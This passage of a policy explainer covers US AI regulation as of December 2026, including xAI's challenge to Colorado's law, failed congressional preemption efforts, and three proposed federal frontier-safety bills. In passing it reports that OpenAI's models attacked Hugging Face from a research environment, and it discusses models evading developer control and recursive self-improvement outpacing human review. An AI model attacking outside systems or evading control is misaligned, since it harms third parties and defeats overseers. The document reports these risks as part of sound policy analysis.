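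Enforcement may also be light at first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need less than half an additional employee.

### The case in December 2026

On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the new act's start date. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that xAI's case could delay that date, but the April order delays only enforcement. Companies will have to comply from January 1, though the attorney general won't initially be able to punish those that don't.

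The length of that gap depends partly on when the attorney general adopts the rules due by January 1. xAI then has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking the law while the case continues. The enforcement ban covers any violation up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. For example, if Colorado adopted the rules on December 15, xAI would have to file by January 12. If the judge then ruled for the state on April 1, the state could pursue only violations from April 16 onward. As written, the order isn't limited to violations by xAI, so other companies benefit too.

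Colorado released draft rules in August that explain when a tool materially influences a decision and what human review requires, according to Byte Back (2026). Businesses asked for more time to comply, and the state replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction from xAI and no ruling on the constitutional claims.

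xAI's challenge to the 2024 act is probably moot, because Colorado repealed that law before it took effect. The equal protection claim would be much weaker against the new act, which has no duty to prevent unequal outcomes and no diversity exception. If xAI dropped that claim, the Justice Department would lose the basis on which it joined the case.

xAI may not even need to fight the new act. The act exempts general chatbots if nobody markets them for important decisions about people and their terms of use prohibit it. To rely on this exemption, xAI would have to give up résumé screening, one of the uses of Grok that it described to the court.

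### Other states and the frontier safety laws

By early December, there was no public sign that the AI Litigation Task Force had sued any other state. Even in Colorado, the Justice Department joined a company's lawsuit instead of filing its own. It announced the move through the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions, without mentioning the task force.

The department took an even smaller step in Minnesota, where it filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to the "nudification" ban, Raw Story reported. A statement of interest lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party.

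The equal protection argument doesn't apply to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws don't require companies to compare results by race or sex. For the same reason, the department couldn't use the Civil Rights Act to join a lawsuit against them. It would have to bring its own claim, ask a judge to let it join a company's case, or file another statement of interest. It would also need a different constitutional argument, such as one based on interstate commerce.

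Colorado was also an unusually easy state to challenge. Its law had not taken effect, and both the governor and the attorney general wanted to change it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is backing a bill to regulate AI more strictly, so he is much less likely to agree to a pause.

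## Why has Congress not overridden the state laws?

Congress, unlike the president, could pass a statute that expressly preempted SB 53 and similar laws, and courts would probably uphold it. Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025, and Trump has repeatedly asked for such a law. But four attempts between May 2025 and summer 2026 failed, and only the first reached a floor vote.

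The most common explanation is that Democrats and some Republicans won't give up state laws unless Congress replaces them with federal protections, and the administration doesn't want strong ones. This explains much of what happened, but Senate rules also made preemption hard to pass, and some opponents would reject it even in exchange for a good federal law.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models, systems or automated decisions systems" (quoted in Axios, 2025). It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, for example.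 But Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act, and California could not have enforced SB 53, which it passed four months later.

The House bill offered no federal AI rules in exchange for its moratorium on state laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law, while a moratorium pauses state law and need not replace it with anything.

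Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium in committee. Its supporters argued that Congress needed time to write a national standard before fifty states wrote their own. That is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but a ten-year pause would have given AI companies little reason to accept a federal law, because they would already have had what they wanted.

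The moratorium's design was also legally risky. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to pass laws. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to be free of certain state rules. Supporters could have argued that the moratorium gave companies such a right, and the Court has accepted similar wording in a law on airlines.

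The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later said that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

### Why the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money

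Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans had 53 seats and were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken that rule.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. His first version would have denied BEAD broadband money to states that enforced AI laws. A later version added $500 million to the program and applied the condition to states that took some of the new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the provision after asking Republicans to make clear that it affected only the $500 million.

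Under this version, a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the money. Split equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, the money would have come to about $9 million each, which California could easily have done without. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put states' existing broadband grants at risk.

The change did not satisfy state officials. Forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version, and in late June seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors.

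### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important holdout in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on several subjects, including children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

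The exemptions did not cover a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If Tennessee ordered an AI music company to block imitations of singers, the company could argue that the necessary filters were an undue burden, and the state might have to win that argument in court before it could protect singers. Child safety groups and others objected that the clause could cancel the exemptions.

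Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

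Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed overriding state AI laws. Cruz voted to remove his own provision but still supported preemption. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was likely to lose, and Republicans who favored it had little to gain from going on record against child safety groups and their own governors.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republican leaders were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. This time they hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, so legislators often try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own.

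In the November post that called for "one Federal Standard", Trump supported adding preemption to the defense bill. Republicans had hoped in the summer to pass preemption without Democrats, but the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so they now needed Democratic support. They never published an agreed text, so it is hard to say which laws the provision would have barred or what Democrats would have gained. The opposition was much the same as before. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress against the provision, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed it.

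On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defense bill was not the right place for the provision and that Republicans would look for another. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the bill passed with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The bill did not preempt state AI laws. Trump signed the December 2025 order nine days after Scalise's statement.

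Congress never voted on the provision, so the episode is weaker evidence than the Senate vote in July. But it shows that leaders who controlled both chambers and had the president's support did not think they could pass a defense bill that included it.

### What the White House asked for in March 2026

The December order told White House advisers to write a legislative proposal. The result, published on March 20, 2026, was a short set of recommendations, not a bill. It had seven headings:

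- **Children and parents:** require age checks and parental controls on AI services that minors are likely to use.
- **Communities:** protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers, speed up permits, and help law enforcement fight AI scams.
- **Creators:** leave it to the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal, and protect people from unauthorized digital copies of themselves.
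- **Free speech:** stop the federal government from pressuring AI companies to censor lawful expression.
- **Innovation:** give companies room to test products under relaxed rules, and use existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI.
- **Workers:** expand AI training and study how AI changes jobs.
- **State laws:** preempt those that place undue burdens on AI.

Under the last heading, the White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else used a model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection. They would also keep control over data center zoning and their own agencies' use of AI.

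According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the frontier safety laws and Colorado's AI Act were among the main targets. The recommendations contained no federal version of the safety frameworks and incident reports that the frontier safety laws require. They offered something on child safety, Blackburn's main concern in 2025, but very little to legislators worried about catastrophic risk.

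The exemption for "generally applicable" laws is also less clear than it sounds. Just Security notes that similar wording in First Amendment law helps courts decide whether a state has singled out religious conduct. Here, courts would ask whether a state had singled out AI, and their answers might surprise the legislators who wrote the exemption. A ban on sexual images of children would be exempt because it applies however someone makes them. A law that requires companion chatbots to check users' ages might not be, because it singles out AI, even though it protects children.

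Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House. According to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026), it would create a single federal rulebook. By April she had endorsements from conservative leaders, child protection groups and advocates for creative workers. Although she had done the most to defeat the moratorium, she was therefore willing to support a national standard if it came with protections she cared about.

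### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

The first serious offer of frontier safety rules in exchange for preemption came on June 4, 2026. Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium a year earlier, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

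For three years, the draft would have preempted state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws of general applicability, or common law claims such as negligence. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging, and part of a California law on watermarks.

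Development would have been hard to separate from deployment. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new model, which looks more like a rule about deployment. The sponsors evidently meant to displace the whole law, but California could have argued that this reporting requirement still applied.

In return, large frontier developers would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws, with some important differences. The table's information on the draft comes from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

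| Duty | State laws | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | 15 days |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside review | Illinois only, from 2028: a yearly audit of compliance with disclosure duties | A federally licensed auditor checks compliance and whether the company's safety framework is adequate |
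| Largest fine | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for later violations in New York | $1 million per day |
| Employee protection | In California, mainly safety staff, including when they report a danger that breaks no law | All employees and contractors, when they report a violation of federal AI law |

The outside review was the biggest improvement. Auditors under the draft would also have had to assess whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which Illinois does not require. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have licensed the auditors and could have revoked the license of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

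The fines would also have been larger. A developer that reported an incident ten days late could have owed up to $10 million, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general could have obtained incident reports and audits on request and sued to enforce the law. Obernolte and Trahan would have given states a role in enforcing the rules, but not in writing them.

The draft covered much more than frontier safety. It would have required employers announcing mass layoffs to say whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of lost jobs it accounted for. It would also have raised penalties for fraud committed with AI and extended a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. These additions gave more legislators a reason to support the bill, but also more groups a reason to oppose it.

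### Who objected to the draft?

Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor on state AI law into "a federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new dangers that Congress had missed. His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

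Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought it offered too little to justify preemption, and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed to stronger state laws on child safety and consumer protection, which is a little unfair because the draft would have left most of those laws in force.

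Carson's objection is harder to meet than Steinhauser's. Congress could satisfy Steinhauser by adding protections, but no list of duties written in 2026 can cover every danger that AI creates later. The three-year limit partly answered Carson's objection, because states would have regained their power just as new problems were likely to appear. The summary gives no expiry date for the federal duties, so companies would still have had to comply with them.

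Timing was a weakness, however, because CAISI would have had to write rules and license auditors before any audits could begin. If that took two years, states would have given up their laws for three years in return for only one year of federal audits.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was too broad. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it.

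Other Democrats were also unconvinced. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not match the scale of the problem. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups as well, but described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

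Opposition from people who wanted fewer federal rules may have mattered just as much. The White House had been skeptical of putting any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two days before the draft came out, Trump had signed an order that made federal review of frontier models voluntary, while Obernolte and Trahan were proposing mandatory audits and daily fines.

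### What became of the draft?

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full draft. On July 23 they introduced its frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act, with the same four cosponsors. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

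According to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the new preemption clause displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, rather than every law aimed at AI development, and left states their authority over consumer protection and children. But unlike the earlier clause, it had no expiry date. ARI complained that states would lose their laws immediately while the federal audit market took years to set up, and that loose drafting might also displace laws protecting patients and consumers.

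The bill then stalled, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Other AI bills were also delayed. House committees had approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December, Trahan had revised the bill again. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that neither this version nor the other two leading frontier AI proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. In six months, Trahan had gone from a three-year ban on state laws about AI development to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

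### Would stronger federal protections have been enough?

Blackburn's record is the clearest evidence that some legislators would accept preemption if it came with federal protections. She rejected the moratorium because Congress had not passed protections first, then wrote a bill that combined protections with a national standard. The three Democrats who supported the June draft also accepted preemption once it came with audits and fines.

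Other Republicans have also wanted federal rules. In September 2026, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the two senators' AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

There is also good evidence of the administration's resistance. Its March recommendations would have removed state safety duties without replacing them. A month earlier it had opposed Utah's frontier bill, which Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* described as fairly light-touch and of little concern to AI companies. The White House was unlikely to welcome stricter national duties after opposing a disclosure bill in one Republican state.

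The administration's position shifted, though. Bullock saw a marked change in how officials talked about AI risk after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and Trump briefly accepted the idea of guardrails in September. He might have signed a bill like the June draft if he wanted preemption badly enough, but Congress never sent him one.

The explanation applies less to people who object to preemption itself. Carson wants states to remain free to go further than Congress, and several Republican governors have defended state power for its own sake. A stricter federal law might not win them over. The Center for American Progress suggests following the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards set a minimum and states keep some authority. That would satisfy many critics, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which the administration wants to end.

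Congress has also never voted on a bill that combined preemption with strong safety duties. The Senate's 99–1 vote was on a moratorium with no federal safety rules, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported the June draft. It could have failed because Democrats thought it too weak, because Republicans thought it too strict, or because Congress passes few complicated bills in an election year.

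### Could preemption still pass in December 2026?

Congress could still override the state laws before its current term ends, but it is unlikely to. By early December, there was no public sign that leaders in either chamber had scheduled a vote on preemption. They could still try to attach it to a spending or defense bill at short notice, but they would again need Democratic votes in the Senate. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

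The Democrats who could provide those votes have little reason to hurry. They won the November elections and will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so they can probably get better terms by waiting. They will then decide which AI bills reach the floor, though they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

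Trump will still be able to veto a bill that adds safety duties but leaves state laws in place. A deal might require Democrats to offer some preemption, and Trump would probably have to accept federal duties he has so far resisted. Until they reach one, the state laws remain in force.

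## What would the proposed federal safety laws change, and who wants them?

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

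- The FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who has revised the bill that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.
- The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, who announced it on December 3 in a release that Targeted News Service carried.
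- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and the text on December 2.

| | Federal position now | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No general AI regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | Same | Same |
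| Developers covered | Those that volunteer | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests models | CAISI, if the company agrees | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Binding safety standards | None | None | Approval required for each model | Yes, set by the government |
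| Approval before release | None, apart from export licenses | No licensing system | Yes | No general license, but models must meet the standards |
| Power to block a model | Mainly export controls | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | None | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | The administration wants to override them | Remain | Remain | Remain |

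### Who would test the models?

Today the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, gets access to a model only if the developer agrees. Under the Accord, companies also choose their own auditors. The three bills would require outside evaluation, but they differ on who would do it.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that check a company's models and safety practices. Andrew Freedman, who runs a group called Fathom that promotes this approach, endorsed the first version of FRONTIER in a statement on Capitol Releases. He argued that AI changes too fast for Congress to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged, but that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, could keep up.

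The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a research environment.

The small number of frontier labs is a good argument for government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. A private verifier with so few possible clients would also be reluctant to risk losing one by giving it a bad report. But the government would have to hire people whom the labs can pay far more, and a private verifier may find it easier to recruit them.

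### What could the government stop?

MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They are partly right, because the Commerce Department required export licenses for certain Anthropic models in June, even though the administration's main order on frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement. MONITOR would replace this improvised export licensing with a domestic requirement for every developer of advanced models.

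David Sacks has predicted that a regulator would create long queues. That would depend mostly on how many models it could review each year. For example, five developers might each finish four models a year, with each review taking 60 days. If the regulator can review all 20, each model comes out 60 days late, but developers can train the next one in the meantime, so they still release 20 a year. If it can review only 15, the backlog grows by five models a year. After three years, 15 models are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year before its review starts. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that OpenAI's proposals for federal evaluations would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

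FRONTIER is closer to the state laws. It would set no binding federal safety standards, and its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. But it would also let a regulator block a model, a power that goes well beyond anything in the California, New York or Illinois laws. Without standards, the regulator would have to decide case by case, and companies could find its decisions hard to predict.

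The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The outline also calls for safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs described the secretary's emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

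The secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed it on March 1, 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI would first have to write the standards and recruit the evaluators. Congress could shorten the delay for duties that need no preparation, such as reporting incidents, which California already requires of developers.

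### Liability and speed limits in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under existing law, the best claim for the wholesaler in the earlier example is a negligence suit against the retailer that ran the agent. The Act would let the wholesaler seek compensation from the developer, which is more likely to be able to pay, though the wholesaler would still have to find out whose model caused the damage.

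The administration can fairly object that the developer may not be at fault. A retailer that gave the agent too much freedom could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the developer. A developer that pays for its customers' carelessness will also charge careful customers more, though it could reduce this problem with contracts that make customers share the cost.

The most novel part of the draft concerns the speed of AI development. CAISI could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems faster than people can check the results.

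Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an inspector can count chips. But a company might stay within a limit on chips and still build a much more capable model by improving its algorithms. A limit on capabilities would close that gap if CAISI had a test that developers couldn't game. The race argument also applies more strongly to a pace limit than to any other duty in the three bills. A pace limit is meant to slow developers down, while a disclosure rule barely does, and it would not bind China unless China agreed to something similar.

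### What do the AI companies want?

The companies now ask for more regulation than the administration does. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei, Musk and Altman backed a slowdown.

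On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported.

Companies have reasons to want the government involved in such limits. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) gave a similar reason for legislation. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but thought a law was necessary to make all companies accept them.

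OpenAI's position has changed several times. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he supported an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By June 2026, OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that included evaluations, outside assessors and liability for severe harms, without blanket protection from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint stated the liability rule as a single principle, and that the rest of the system would depend on turning that principle into a workable standard.

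Anthropic has a draft bill of its own. It circulated the draft privately to members of Congress until Politico obtained a copy in October, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts. Under the draft:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
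- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess each lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.
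- Federal law would preempt some state AI laws.

A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said that it represented policies Anthropic had openly advocated since June.

Safety advocates were unimpressed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. The word "imminent" sets a high bar. A model that could help someone build a weapon in a year's time might not meet it, even though the safest time to stop such a model is before its release.

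Anthropic has had its own reasons to want clear limits on the government's power since the Pentagon blacklisted it and the Commerce Department restricted its models. A statute defining exactly when officials may block a model would protect any developer from similar treatment. The same limits would also protect a developer whose model was dangerous, so the threshold for blocking a model matters a great deal.

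### The money against regulation

Some investors and companies have paid to elect candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its major backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who joined Altman's call for limits fifteen months later. The group says it wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

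On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, expects AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent in the midterms.

A company's public statements and political spending can therefore support different policies. Brockman could reasonably want both strict federal limits on superintelligence and fewer state laws, but legislators have to consider which goal the spending mostly supports.

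### How are Republicans divided?

Republicans in Congress broadly fall into three groups. One, which includes Ted Cruz of Texas, wants less regulation. In September 2025 Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hinder their work.

Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida want federal rules mainly for the sake of uniformity. When they introduced the original FRONTIER Act, Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Franklin stressed that it covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to its summary, the bill was meant in part to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's revision sacrificed much of that uniformity by leaving stronger state laws in place, which may explain why Obernolte has not signed on.

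The third group cares more about safety, and some of its members also defend the states. Maloy said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, and that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah", her state, where the White House helped stop a frontier safety bill. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory testing of advanced models. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill in September to require a "kill switch", according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsored a shutdown bill in the House with Ted Lieu, and has since argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

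Some of Trump's allies outside Congress agree with this group. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, said in August that the national security risks justified at least a basic regulatory framework, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026).

Public support for safeguards has not yet produced many Republican votes. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three current proposals.

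### What do voters think?

Polls consistently find that most Americans, including most Republicans, want rules for AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation concerned with technological competition with China. Asked to choose, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules.

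The Gallup question is a fair test of support for regulation because Gallup told respondents that regulation could slow AI development. The sponsor also had no obvious reason to exaggerate that support. However, Gallup didn't tell respondents how much slower development would be, or what would happen if China didn't slow down too.

Other polls deserve more caution. When Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill in July 2026, Lieu's office cited a poll finding from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, that 86 percent of voters wanted a guaranteed way to shut down advanced AI. The announcement didn't include the exact question or the number of people surveyed. Few people would object to an off switch if the question didn't mention its possible drawbacks. Transformer's own poll, published in December, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

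None of these surveys included a question about FRONTIER, MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act. A voter who supports "rules" might be content with SB 53 or might want a licensing agency. AI was also rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, according to Smith, so a senator who ignores these majorities may not lose many votes.

### What did the midterms change?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and be able to subpoena AI companies and federal officials. In September, Nix (2026) found in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers agreed little on what to do, and no AI safety bill had a scheduled vote.

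The Democrats have not settled on one bill. In October, Maria Cantwell, who as the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee would normally become its chair, set out six principles for governing AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Lieu said in June that the House Democrats' AI commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Trahan has urged her party to act before the 2028 election.

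Investors seem to have expected the change to hurt technology companies. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, but the election may not have been the only cause, and a Democratic Congress could affect taxes, data centers and competition policy as well as AI safety.

Even with control of Congress, the Democrats wouldn't have enough votes to make law alone. They would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. In August he said that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", so a veto of MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act seems likely. To override a veto, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member voted. If the Democrats had 230 seats and stayed united, they would have to win over 60 Republicans, of whom Maloy would be the first.

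Democrats could try to avoid a veto by attaching safety rules to the annual defense bill, as Republicans tried to do in 2025 with preemption of state AI laws. Because a president must sign or veto a whole bill, Trump would have to decide whether stopping the rules was worth losing the rest. But Republican senators could use the filibuster to keep the rules out, just as Democratic opposition helped keep preemption out.

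### Should Congress pass a narrow law or a strong one?

Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could produce a better law. Members of the new Congress want heavy regulation and the administration wants very little, so a bill that both would accept might address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

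The government's recent conduct gives libertarians another reason to want a narrow law. Under MONITOR, officials could refuse to approve a model, and a company that had angered the White House might suspect the refusal was punishment. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Jacobs and Maloy promise due process in the SAFE AI Act, but a court might take months to overturn a wrongful decision, and by then the model could be out of date.

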